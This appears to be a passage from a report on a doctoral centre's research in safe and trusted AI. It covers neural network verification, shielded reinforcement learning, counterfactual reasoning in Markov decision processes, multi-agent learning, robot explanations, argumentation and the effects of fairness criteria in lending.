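β-CROWN, which won the field's competition in 2021, also uses branch and bound, but with cheaper bounds and a graphics processor. The semidefinite method proved more on two of the three networks, and on the largest it came within three points of the ceiling. But it took over an hour per picture on a network with only 1,000 hidden units, against about three minutes for β-CROWN. It also lost clearly on the 800-unit network, which has the most layers. The method looks useful for settling difficult questions about small networks, and much less promising for large ones.

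### Rotation and blur

A camera on a car is more likely to tilt or shake than to produce independent noise on every pixel, although such noise is mathematically convenient. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024), Ben Batten, whose PhD the centre funded, worked with Zheng and colleagues to verify networks against rotation, shearing, scaling and sideways shifts.

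When an image rotates, different parts of the scene pass across each pixel, so the pixel's brightness plotted against the angle forms a curve. The verifier needs straight-line bounds above and below this curve. Earlier methods used a constant or a single sloping line on each side, while Batten and colleagues used two joined segments, which follow the curve more closely. Their program calculates the pixel's brightness at randomly sampled angles and fits the segments to these values. Because the curve might still cross a segment between two samples, the program uses how fast the brightness can change to limit how far the curve could go past the segment, then moves the segments outwards by that amount. The bounds then hold at every angle in the range.

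They tried this on 50 MNIST digits, with 30 minutes for each. On a small convolutional network, the share of digits they could prove robust rose from 20% to 48% for rotations of 10 degrees, and from 0% to 32% for shifts. On a six-layer network of a different design, they could prove almost none of the digits robust, but with the tighter bounds the verifier found counterexamples for 32% of the digits instead of 12% for rotations of 15 degrees.

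DeepG, an earlier system, had certified 54.2% of a set of CIFAR-10 pictures against a small combined rotation and shear. Batten and colleagues reached 66% with the new bounds, but they reached 65% with single lines on each side, so nearly all the improvement came from using a stronger verifier.

Brückner took on camera shake. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, used the fact that blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. A small grid of weights, called a kernel, specifies the average. For a diagonal shake of strength $z$, from 0 (no blur) to 1 (full blur), their kernel is

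$$P(z) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & z/3 \\ 0 & 1 - 2z/3 & 0 \\ z/3 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If a pixel has brightness 0.9 and its two neighbours on that diagonal have brightness 0.3 and 0.6, full blur changes it to the average of all three, 0.6, and blur of strength $z$ changes it to $0.9 - 0.3z$. Every other pixel is also a straight-line function of the same $z$. Brückner and Lomuscio put these formulas in front of the network as an extra layer, so the verifier works on a network with a single input, the strength of the blur. It can then split the range of $z$ into pieces and check each one, which would be infeasible with 784 independent pixels.

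The method they compared it with let each pixel vary separately between the darkest and brightest values in its neighbourhood. That range includes a huge number of images that camera shake would not produce, and the method proved none of the properties on their networks. Their own method proved most of the properties they tried when the kernel was small and the blur weak, and some when the kernel was larger and the blur stronger.

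This precision makes the guarantee narrow, so a proof about 45-degree shake does not cover 40-degree shake. $P(z)$ also only approximates the effect of a shorter shake, because it blends the sharp picture with the fully blurred one. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026) presents a tool, VeriDou, that covers a continuous range of such distortions and combines them with independent noise.

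### Tree ensembles

Atri Sharma's work on robust tree ensembles, which are machine learning models but not neural networks, appeared in 2025 at UAI, a conference on uncertainty in AI. Before joining the centre, Sharma worked on machine learning in healthcare and, according to STAI CDT, found that experts lacked trust in the models, partly because the models' predictions were fragile.

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether income is above £30,000, and gives the output at the end of the path. An ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees. Verifying one tree is easy because the verifier can list every possible output by following both paths wherever the permitted change to an input could push it across a threshold.

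Tree ensembles have the same problem as the ReLU example. Suppose one tree outputs 2 if income is above £30,000 and 0 otherwise, and another does the opposite. The total is always 2, but a verifier that bounds each tree separately can only prove that it is at most 4. To get a tighter bound, it has to check which paths can occur together, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees. So even a model made entirely of readable rules can be hard to verify if it has enough of them.

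### How large a network can be

Benedikt Brückner wrote in his STAI CDT student profile that existing algorithms often scale so poorly that large state-of-the-art networks are impossible to verify. Verifiers have improved since, mainly because many changes have made their basic steps more efficient.

One of these was joint work by Henriksen and Brückner. *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues, 2025) sped up the calculation of bounds. In a deep network, the most precise way to bound a unit is to trace its formula back through all the earlier layers, which is slow. The new method checks at each layer whether the bounds found so far are enough to show that the unit is stable, and if so stops refining them. The paper's worked example begins with the same $h_1$ and $h_2$ as the network above and feeds $h_1 + h_2$ into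 another ReLU. Neither $h_1$ nor $h_2$ can be negative, so the new unit is always active and needs no relaxation.

This loses no precision. Kouvaros and colleagues tested it on networks with between 92,000 and 21.8 million weights. It made little or no difference to the small ones, but gave gains of up to 40% on ResNet18 and ResNet34, two well-known image classifiers. Tens of millions of weights is therefore a reasonable figure for the size of network on which researchers now run these methods. That figure isn't directly comparable with VeriNet's 56,384, which counts ReLUs. Also, the bounds calculated for a network may not be tight enough to prove much.

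Other groups have worked on the same bottlenecks. Some verifiers tighten a relaxation with cutting planes, extra constraints that remove impossible outputs and keep all the real ones. Zhou, Brix and colleagues explain in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) that these constraints used to come from general-purpose solvers that couldn't cope with large networks. They derived them from the structure of the verification problem instead. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a verifier that prioritises branches that look likely to contain a counterexample.

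α,β-CROWN won the 2025 Verification of Neural Networks Competition. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes one of its components, which uses constraints the verifier has already collected to shrink the region it still has to check. In some cases this cut the number of subproblems by 96%, a 25-fold reduction. But in the worst case each extra unit that needs splitting doubles the work, so that reduction would offset only four or five more units. Verifiers can handle networks of this size only because typical cases need much less work than the worst case.

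Researchers are also studying models other than classifiers. The 2026 publications of SAIL's *Dr Benedikt Brückner* include a method for object detectors, which must locate objects as well as identify them, and a paper on models that combine vision with language. Brückner also trains networks to be robust, since networks with ordinary training are often both vulnerable to attack and difficult to verify.

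Even so, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, about 8,000 times as many as the largest network in the back-substitution experiments. It is also unclear what local robustness would mean for a model that writes text, because a tiny change to a question, such as adding the word "not", can rightly change the whole answer.

### Testing where proof is out of reach

Shahin Honarvar, another of the centre's students, worked on language models that write code. Honarvar, Mark van der Wilk and Alastair Donaldson built a benchmark called Turbulence, which they presented at ICST, a software-testing conference, in 2025. Its approach resembles local robustness verification but uses tests instead of proofs.

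Turbulence consists of programming questions with blanks in them. A simple one might ask for a function that adds up the numbers in a list from position *a* to position *b*. Filling in different values for *a* and *b* produces a neighbourhood of almost identical questions. Each template has its own program that tests the model's code, so people don't have to mark the answers by hand.

If a model fails every version of a question in a neighbourhood, it can't do the task. If it solves nearly all of them but fails for a few particular values, it has probably not learned to solve the general problem, even though it would most likely have passed an ordinary benchmark that included only one version. Honarvar and colleagues found this second pattern in all five of the models they tested, which came from OpenAI, Cohere and Meta. They ran each model at two settings of temperature, which controls how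 random the answers are.

Turbulence gives much weaker assurance than a verifier. It uses a finite sample of questions, and its checking programs also rely on tests, so faulty code can occasionally pass. But it needs only the model's answers, so it works on models of any size. The five models tested, including GPT-4, date from 2023. Later models write code far better, so many of the specific gaps have probably closed. The templates can still generate new questions for newer models, which makes the benchmark harder to memorise than a fixed list of questions.

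## How can a learning agent be kept within stated safety limits?

An agent is a system, such as a robot or a game-playing program, that acts repeatedly, with each action changing the situation it faces next. An action that looks harmless can therefore lead to an accident many steps later. Three of the centre's students, Alexander Goodall, Jessica Lally and Aamal Hussain, have proved results about how agents behave, mostly in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error.

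At any moment the agent is in some state, such as a robot's position and speed. It takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a number called the reward. The rule that picks an action in each state is the agent's policy. Training adjusts the policy to make the total reward as large as possible, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \qquad (0 < \gamma < 1)$$

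The standard mathematical description of this is a Markov decision process. It lists the states, actions and rewards, and gives the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent normally starts without knowing them.

### Why a penalty gives no guarantee

One way to discourage accidents is to deduct points for them. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for delivering by a short route, where it hits somebody once in 100 trips, and 8 points by a long route, where it never hits anyone. With a penalty of 100 points per collision, the short route averages 10 − 1 = 9 points, so the robot learns to take it. With a penalty of 500, the short route averages only 5 points, so the robot learns to take the long route.

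The designer therefore has to know the risk of a collision to choose the penalty. An extremely high penalty can fail, because if the long route carries even a tiny risk, the robot may score best by never leaving its charging point. The robot also learns about the penalty only by hitting people.

A more careful version, called a Lagrangian method, limits the average harm from accidents and adjusts the penalty during training until the agent keeps to the limit. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) point out in *RECREG* that such limits hold only on average, so a limit of one collision per 100 trips still allows collisions.

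### Checking an action before taking it

A shield checks each action the agent proposes and replaces it with a safer one when necessary, without changing the reward. In the original version, designers write the safety rule in temporal logic and supply a model of how the environment behaves. A program then works out in advance which actions are safe. This gives a strong guarantee, but only when designers can write an accurate model.

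*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) replaces the hand-written model with one the agent learns from its own experience. The centre funded the work, and Goodall, who is at Imperial, presented it at ECAI, a European AI conference.

One of their test cases was Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers while its oxygen runs down. The safety rule was

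$$(\text{surface} \Rightarrow \text{diver}) \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{hit} \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{out-of-oxygen}.$$

In the game, the submarine may be at the surface only with a diver aboard, and it must never be hit or run out of oxygen. The method still needs a person to say which states count as "hit" or "surface", but not to describe how the game works.

The agent uses DreamerV3, an existing system that learns to compress each screen into a short list of numbers and predict how an action will change that list. Goodall and Belardinelli added a prediction of whether the agent would break the safety rule. They then trained two policies inside this model, a task policy that maximises the score and a backup policy that only minimises violations.

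Before each real move, the shield simulates 512 futures, each starting with the proposed action and continuing under the task policy for 15 steps. Errors build up in longer simulations, so a separate network estimates the danger beyond step 15, which extends the horizon to 30 steps. The shield then counts the futures without a violation.

In the experiments, the acceptable chance of a violation within the horizon was 10%, with a margin of 9 percentage points for error in the estimate. An action therefore passed only if at most 1% of the simulated futures, or five of the 512, contained a violation. If it failed, the backup policy chose the action instead.

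### How many simulated futures are enough?

Each simulated future either contains a violation or doesn't, so estimating the risk is like estimating the bias of a coin by tossing it. Let $\mu$ be the true probability of staying safe and $\tilde\mu$ the share of $m$ simulated futures that were safe. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance of a bad estimate:

$$\Pr\big(|\tilde\mu - \mu| \ge \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

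To keep this chance below $\delta$, we set the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solve for $m$:

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of at most $\varepsilon = 0.1$ with 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), this gives $3.689 / 0.02 = 184.4$, so 185 runs are enough. If 180 of them (97.3%) are safe, the true probability of a safe run is at least 87.3%, with 95% confidence. The method is practical because the number of runs doesn't depend on how complicated the game is, but halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples that number.

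The simulated futures come from the learned model, but this calculation assumes they come from the real environment. The 185 runs therefore give a reliable estimate only of what would happen in the model. If the model wrongly predicts that enemy submarines never fire, every simulated future may be safe, and more runs won't correct the error.

Goodall and Belardinelli deal with this in a second theorem. It requires four times as many runs, 738 in this example, because sampling can now account for only half of the permitted error. The model's next-step probabilities must also be within $\varepsilon/n$ of the real ones in every state, measured by total variation distance, where $n$ is the number of steps in the horizon. This limit shrinks as the horizon grows because small errors at each step can add up.

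At the settings used in the experiments, 512 runs of a perfect model would give an estimate off by more than 0.09 only about 0.05% of the time. For a learned model, the theorem gives only about 75% confidence that the estimate is within 0.09, and it requires the model's error to be no more than 0.09/30 = 0.003 in every state. Training DreamerV3 reduces the error but doesn't show that it is below 0.003 everywhere. Goodall and Belardinelli call the requirement "quite strong" and suggest that accuracy in the states relevant to safety may be enough.

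### What happened in the games

They tested the shield on five Atari games, with 10 million moves of training in each. They compared it with plain DreamerV3 and a Lagrangian version of it.

| Game | Violations, plain | Violations, Lagrangian | Violations, shield | Best score, plain | Best score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
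| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shield had the fewest violations of the three in every game, while the Lagrangian method did worse in two games than using no safety measure. The shield also raised the best score in three games, with the largest gain in Seaquest, where a submarine that avoids being hit survives to rescue more divers.

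The evidence is limited because each result comes from a single training run, and reinforcement learning can vary a lot between runs. In Enduro, a driving game, two ordinary learning programs with no safety measures had fewer violations (129,012 and 108,000) than the shielded agent. In Seaquest, the shielded agent still had 40,147 violations, which is far from safe. Some were unavoidable because the agent starts with an untrained model and backup policy, so the shield can do little early in training. Early violations are tolerable in a video game, but they would rule out training this way on a real road.

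### When the goal and the safety rule conflict

In Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks, a robot has to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. The quickest route often goes straight through a hazard, so safety conflicts with score. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, found that the original method gave erratic results there. The task policy would steer towards the hazard, the shield would brake, and the task policy would then select the same route again. Its training did not take the shield's repeated overrides into account.

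They dealt with this by keeping the shield and adding a penalty for predicted violations to the task policy's training. On the simplest task, the agent averaged about 9,400 violations over five runs, compared with about 25,000 with the Lagrangian method. Its average score was also lower, at 17.3 compared with 19.2. On a harder task, violations fell from about 52,000 to 30,000, but the score fell by a third, from 15.8 to 10.6.

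In a run ten times as long, the simple penalty became unstable. Two more elaborate versions were more stable. One finds simulated futures that break the rule and reduces the influence of their rewards on training, so that the agent doesn't learn from rewards it could earn only by being unsafe.

### A backup controller with its own proof

The Atari shield hands over to a backup policy that was itself learned by trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead starts with a simple controller that engineers have designed in advance and a region of states in which that controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For a pole balanced on a cart, the region might contain the states in which the pole is nearly upright and moving slowly.

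The shield allows an action if the backup controller could then return the system to this region within a set number of steps without breaking a safety limit. It predicts those steps using Gaussian processes, statistical models that give both a best guess and a range for each prediction. The range is wide where the agent has little data. The shield calculates how the ranges grow from step to step and checks that they stay within the limits.

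Calculating the risk avoids having to estimate it from many simulated futures. The experiments mostly allowed a risk of one in 100,000 per step, and Hoeffding's formula would require about 18 billion simulated futures to estimate a risk that precisely. The formula requires more samples than necessary for rare events, but even the most efficient test would need around 300,000 futures without a single violation to show with 95% confidence that the risk was that low, and this would have to be repeated for every action.

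By the end of training, the shielded agent had no violations in any of the ten test environments. PPO-Lag, a Lagrangian method, broke the safety limits essentially every time in four of them. In one obstacle course, PPO-Lag scored 34.2 to the shielded agent's 22.9, as one would expect if the fastest way to the target goes through the obstacle. The comparison is uneven because PPO-Lag had no ready-made controller.

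Goodall and Belardinelli's proof assumes that the system changes smoothly, that the Gaussian processes give ranges that reliably contain the true values, and that bell curves describe the uncertainty well enough. It also takes the backup controller and its safe region as given. The agent violated the safety limits early in training, before the Gaussian processes had enough data to give reliable ranges.

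The most revealing test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forwards. The safe region was so small that the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The robot committed no violations and scored exactly the 1,000 points available for staying upright. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the method depends on the quality of the backup controller and the size of its safe region, and that finding large enough regions for complicated robots is an open problem.

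### Limiting the risk over a whole run

A shield that tolerates a 10% risk over the next 30 steps can still allow a much higher risk over a long run. If the risk were 10% in each block of 30 steps, the chance of at least one violation in 300 steps would be $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Goodall and Belardinelli's latest method, RECREG, limits the risk over the whole run. At step $t$ the shield allows an action only if its risk is below $\varepsilon_t$, and the designer chooses these limits so that they add up to no more than $\varepsilon$. The total risk then can't exceed $\varepsilon$, however long the run is.

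The Atari shield simulates what happens if the task policy stays in charge, whereas RECREG estimates the risk if the agent takes the proposed action and the backup policy takes over immediately afterwards. For example, a car may approach a bend quickly as long as it can still brake in time. This lets the agent do more, and the guarantee holds however badly the task policy is trained. Any action the shield rejects gets a value of zero in the task policy's training, which addresses the problem of the robot that keeps heading for the same hazard.

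Safety rules can also depend on history. One rule for Seaquest requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A single screen doesn't show how long ago that happened, so the rule is written as an automaton with 31 states that works like a countdown. In small worlds, RECREG combines the world and its rule's automaton into one larger decision process. In Seaquest, it instead uses a learned model that carries a summary of earlier screens.

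What RECREG guarantees depends on how much the designer knows at the start:

| Starting knowledge | How the shield finds the risk | When the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|
| The exact transition probabilities | Calculates it | From the first step |
| None, but the agent counts where each action leads | Calculates it from the estimated probabilities | With high probability, after enough visits to every state and action |
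| None, and the agent builds no model | Learns it directly from experience | In the limit, as training continues indefinitely |

For a small world with 100 states and four actions, a ten-step horizon, a permitted error of 1% and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 900 million visits to each combination of state and action, before any constant factor. This bound is probably very pessimistic, because in Goodall and Belardinelli's experiments on small worlds, RECREG reached the required level of safety in almost every case. The exceptions were mainly in the larger of these worlds.

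All three versions assume that the backup policy is safe enough from the starting states and that the danger of an action becomes apparent within a fixed number of steps. A shield that looks 100 steps ahead would miss a slow leak that causes an explosion after 1,000 steps.

For games with too many states to list, RECREG uses DreamerV3 again. Over five runs of Seaquest, its average score was higher than those of both the older shield and the Lagrangian method, and its average violation rate was low. The proofs apply here only if the learned model is accurate enough, a weakness RECREG shares with the 2023 method.

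### Would another action have helped?

After an accident, investigators will want to know which of the agent's choices mattered. Lally, a student at King's, studies this kind of question with Kazemi and Paoletti in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025). They ask what would have happened at a particular step if the agent had acted differently, given what did happen.

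This differs from predicting what an action usually does. Suppose 70% of patients with some condition recover on drug A and 80% on drug B, and one patient took A and got worse. The chance that B would have worked for this patient can't be assumed to be 80%, because that figure covers all patients, and this one is among the 30% who don't recover on A.

Of 100 such patients, 80 would recover on B and 70 on A. At most 70 of the 80 would also recover on A, so B would save at least ten of the 30 whom A fails, and possibly all 30. The chance that B would have saved this patient is therefore between 33% and 100%. More data on the two recovery rates can't narrow this range, because nobody ever sees the same patient at the same moment on both drugs.

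Most earlier researchers got a single answer by assuming a particular structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each outcome from the state, the action and chance. The most popular model, Gumbel-max, gives exactly 33% in this example. Other models fit the same recovery rates just as well but give different answers, so the exact figure depends on which model is assumed.

Lally and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest answers that any compatible model allows. Brute force is feasible only for tiny problems, since even ten states and four actions give chance $10^{40}$ ways to assign an outcome to every state and action. The researchers proved that the problem reduces to short formulas in a Markov decision process, and their program ran 4 to 251 times faster than the Gumbel-max method.

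The formulas assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly and that no unmeasured factor affects both the action and the outcome. Two optional assumptions narrow the range further. Under counterfactual stability, the outcome would have changed only if the other action made some alternative outcome relatively more likely. Under monotonicity, an outcome that was possible but didn't happen can't be more likely in the imagined case than it normally is. For the patient, monotonicity lowers the top of the range from 100% to 80%.

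Monotonicity is easy to doubt in medicine, because A and B may suit different kinds of patient. Failing on A would then be a sign that B would work, and the true answer could be above 80%. Lally and colleagues also give formulas that don't rely on these assumptions, so a domain expert can drop the assumptions.

They used the ranges to find policies with the best worst-case performance. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, their policies had an average worst-case score of 1,660, against −85 for Gumbel-max. Their method maximises this score, so it was bound to do better, but not necessarily by this much. When they started from a catastrophic course of treatment, Gumbel-max did better on average, though neither policy reliably improved on what had happened.

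The ranges can also be too wide to be much use. In a simple grid world, the average width was 0.08 when the outcomes of moves were fairly predictable and 0.55 when they weren't, so a typical range in the second case would be something like 20% to 75%.

According to STAI CDT's *Advancing AI Safety* (2025), Lally presented on a related problem in May 2025 at CLeaR, a conference on causal learning. If an imagined course of events drifts far enough from the real one, what really happened may no longer provide any information about it. In *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) showed that this happens in the Gumbel-max model whenever the real and imagined steps have no possible next state in common. The answer then becomes a prediction for patients in general, although it still looks like a statement about this patient.

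Their algorithm removes actions that lead to such states. It can also relax the rule so that the real events must have an influence only once within a given number of steps. The result applies only to Gumbel-max. Under the later bounds, a causal model may still link two steps that have no outcomes in common, and the data don't show how strong that link is.

The least realistic assumption was that the probabilities are known exactly, since hospitals estimate them from limited records. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) replace each probability with an interval and derive bounds that hold for every value inside it. They also look for the smallest set of changed actions that would have led to a better outcome under every model compatible with the data. If changing one dose would have saved the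 patient under the best estimate but not under other estimates the data allow, the method doesn't count that change as sufficient.

### Many agents learning at once

Goodall's shields and Lally's bounds model the environment with fixed probabilities. Those probabilities change when the environment contains other learning agents, because each agent changes the others' environment as it learns. Hussain, who joined the centre in 2019, studied when such agents converge to stable behaviour. STAI CDT's *Theses* lists the 2024 thesis as "Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi Agent Q-Learning Dynamics".

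In Q-learning, an agent keeps a running estimate $Q_a$ of how much each action $a$ pays. In the version Hussain studied, it chooses action $a$ with probability

$$x_a = \frac{e^{Q_a/T}}{\sum_b e^{Q_b/T}},$$

where $T$ is the exploration rate. If one action pays 1 and the other pays 0, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time at $T = 1$, but only 52% of the time at $T = 10$. At $T = 0.1$ it almost never picks the worse one.

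The group converges if all these probabilities stop changing. It has then reached a quantal response equilibrium, in which every agent's probabilities already match the payoffs that the other agents' behaviour produces. The probabilities may instead keep cycling, as when two rock-paper-scissors players keep adjusting to each other's last move.

Hussain and co-authors proved in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) that Q-learning converges to a single equilibrium if the agents explore enough. They studied agents in a network, each playing a game with its neighbours, and found that the exploration required depends on the network's structure, not the total number of agents.

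A rough calculation for games with two actions shows why. Suppose that I have $k$ neighbours, and that one neighbour switching actions changes the payoff advantage of my first action by at most $c$. If each neighbour shifts its probabilities by a small amount $h$, my payoff advantage changes by at most $kch$, so my own probabilities shift by at most $kch/4T$, by the formula for $x_a$. When $T$ is greater than $kc/4$, each reaction is smaller than the change that caused it, and the group's probabilities settle.

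Each agent in a ring has two neighbours, so with $c = 2$ the threshold for $T$ is 1, whether the ring has 15 members or 15,000. If 15 agents all play each other, each has 14 neighbours and the threshold is 7. Keeping $T$ above the threshold is sufficient for a group to settle, but a group may also settle with less exploration. In the simulations, the amount needed varied a good deal from game to game.

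Agents that explore a lot often choose actions they already estimate to be worse, and at a very high $T$ they settle into near-random behaviour. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) therefore tests a scheme that adjusts exploration as the agents learn. Across 500 randomly generated games, the scheme reduced how much an agent could gain by changing only its own behaviour.

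Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the agents' behaviour settles, possibly on something harmful. It also applies to repeated games with fixed payoffs, which are much simpler than an environment where actions lead to new states.

The number of agents matters again when agents have more neighbours in larger networks. *Convergence and Connectivity* (2025), another paper Hussain co-wrote, studies random networks in which any two agents are linked with probability $p$. In a network of 100 agents, each has about 10 neighbours on average when $p = 0.1$ and about 50 when $p = 0.5$. In simulations, the exploration needed for all 50 trial runs to converge rose with the number of agents, and rose faster when $p$ was higher.

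## What has the centre found about explanation, fairness and responsible use?

A proof can show that a lender's software follows its specification, but rejected applicants may still find the decision baffling or unfair, and they may not have been asked what the specification should contain. The centre's definition of trust also covers these problems, because it requires people's confidence in a system's decisions to be well placed. Several students have studied these problems, mostly with surveys, interviews and simulations rather than proofs.

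### When people want an explanation

People would soon tire of a robot that explained every movement. According to STAI CDT's *Lennart Wachowiak has paper accepted to HRI2024* (2024), Lennart Wachowiak, who joined the centre in 2021, wanted to know which events make people want an explanation, so that researchers could meet a real need and not just solve an engineering problem.

*When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (Wachowiak et al., 2024) reports a study in which 186 participants watched 16 videos of people interacting with robots. The videos covered seven types of situation, including successful interactions, errors and tasks the robot couldn't do. Participants then rated ways the robot might respond, such as explaining why it had acted as it did, apologising or asking for help.

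An explanation was among the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except when the robot behaved normally and succeeded. Apologies and requests for help suited far fewer situations. The researchers found no significant correlations between these preferences and personal factors, such as a participant's general attitude to robots. A designer could reasonably start by having the robot give every user an explanation when something goes wrong and otherwise stay quiet.

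However, people who ask for explanations in a survey after watching a video may ignore them once they live with a robot and have seen it make the same mistake many times. The rule also doesn't specify what the robot should be able to explain. The dataset in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) contains 1,893 questions that 100 people wanted to ask household robots. Besides "why" questions, they asked for details of how the robot did a task and what it would do in hypothetical situations.

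Hana Kopecka, from the first cohort, studied how people's preferences for AI explanations depend on the person and the robot. Kopecka's 2025 thesis is titled "Preferences for AI Explanations: Considering the Role of User and Robot Characteristics". In a related 2024 paper, Kopecka worked with Jose Such and Michael Luck, the centre's founding Director, on the role of culture and cognitive style, which is roughly how a person tends to think. This research is compatible with Wachowiak's finding about personal factors, since people may agree that a robot should explain an error but want different things from the explanation.

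Giving people the explanation they expect can also mislead them. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) sorts the explanations people expect from robots by whether they refer to knowledge, desires, perceptions or feelings. One example, for a robot that looked very human, was that it "was fed up of being inside". Household robots don't get fed up, so this explanation would be false. Users might still like it and trust the robot more without good reason. Sophia Kalanovska's 2024 thesis dealt with this problem for image-recognition networks, and was about generating "faithful" explanations, meaning ones that reflect what the network computed.

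### Computational argumentation

Computational argumentation, Elizabeth Black's field, lets people who receive an explanation respond to it. A program stores a set of arguments and which ones attack which. It accepts every argument that has no attackers and rejects whatever those arguments attack. It then accepts any argument whose attackers are all rejected, and repeats these steps until nothing changes.

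The earlier loan dispute needs a third argument to show how defence works:

- **A:** The lender should refuse the loan because this applicant owes too much.
- **B:** Half of that debt is a student loan, which the lender's policy exempts.
- **C:** The policy exempts only government student loans, and this one came from a bank.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so the program accepts it and rejects B. With B rejected, the program accepts A and the refusal stands. The applicant can see that the decision depends on C. A letter showing that the loan did come from the government would defeat C, which would bring back B and overturn the refusal. The program doesn't check whether the arguments are true, so it will reach a bad decision if somebody gives it bad arguments.

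STAI CDT reports that its students have used argumentation in several ways. Elfia Bezou-Vrakatseli has worked on classifying the patterns of argument in ethical reasoning. Gabriel Freedman applied argument mining, which extracts arguments from ordinary text, to detecting scientific fraud. Bezou-Vrakatseli and Madeleine Waller also edit the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI*, a collection of papers by PhD students, and have taught tutorials on the subject at AI conferences. Fabrizio Russo has tried to make data-driven AI open to challenge, as arguments are, with what Russo calls "contestable neural networks".

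### How a fair classifier can leave a group worse off

Researchers often measure fairness by comparing how a classifier treats two groups. One criterion, demographic parity, requires it to approve the same share of each group. Bias mitigation methods adjust a classifier to meet such a criterion, usually on the assumption that this will help the disadvantaged group. Mackenzie Jorgensen, who joined the centre in 2020, tested that assumption with Richert and other colleagues in *Not So Fair* (2023) by simulating a lender and measuring how its customers' credit scores changed.

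In the simulation, a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150. These figures come from a 2018 study by Lydia Liu and colleagues. If $p$ is the probability that an applicant will repay, a loan changes the applicant's score on average by

$$75p - 150(1 - p),$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above two thirds. An applicant with a 60% chance of repaying would lose 15 points on average, so approval isn't necessarily a favour.

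A small example shows what this does to a group. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from an advantaged group, of whom 75 would repay a loan. It approves 70 of them, and 66 of those repay. It also has 100 applicants from a disadvantaged group, of whom only 34 would repay. The lender could treat the second group in three ways:

| Rule | Approved | Repay | Default | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
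| No fairness rule | 20 | 16 | 4 | +6 |
| Approve the same share of those who would repay | 50 | 30 | 20 | −7.5 |
| Approve the same share of all applicants | 70 | 34 | 36 | −28.5 |

Under the last rule, demographic parity, the lender approves every applicant who would repay, but it can reach 70 approvals only by also lending to 36 people who will default. The average covers all 100 applicants, including those the lender turns down, whose scores don't change.

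Jorgensen and colleagues used about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003 to simulate 100,000 applicants, 12% Black and 88% White, each with a credit score and a label for whether they would repay. About a third of the Black applicants were labelled as repaying. They then trained four common types of machine-learning model on 70% of the data, with and without each of five fairness criteria, and tested them on the rest.

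The mitigation worked by its own standard. For a decision tree, it cut the gap in approval rates from 49 percentage points to less than half a point, while accuracy fell only from 88% to 85%. But four of the five criteria left Black applicants worse off than no mitigation.

An earlier workshop paper gives the size of the effect. Jorgensen, Black and colleagues, in *Supposedly Fair Classification Systems and Their Impacts*, used the same credit data and the same gains and losses. Their results for a decision tree, in average points per applicant, were:

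| Criterion | What must be equal for both groups | Black group | White group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | +6.3 | +39.3 |
| Demographic parity | Share of applicants approved | −38.4 | +39.5 |
| Equality of opportunity | Share approved among those who would repay | −14.1 | +39.6 |
| False positive rate parity | Share approved among those who would default | −4.5 | +39.5 |
| Equalised odds | Shares approved among those who would repay and among those who would default | −4.2 | +38.2 |
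| Error rate parity | Share of decisions that are wrong | +6.3 | +36.9 |

Error rate parity did not harm the Black group, but *Not So Fair* reports an original gap in error rates of only about four points, so there was little to correct. Under demographic parity, a gentler mitigation algorithm did less harm, with an average loss of 23 points instead of 38. However, it left a 28-point gap in approval rates, so it did less harm partly because it fell further short of parity.

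The results depend on the size of the loss from a default. When Jorgensen and colleagues set the average gain and loss at 100 points each, only demographic parity gave the Black group an overall loss, although four of the five criteria still did worse than no mitigation. The researchers also made eight more training datasets with different proportions of Black applicants and of Black applicants who would repay. Models trained on these rarely did better for Black applicants in the original population than the unmitigated model.

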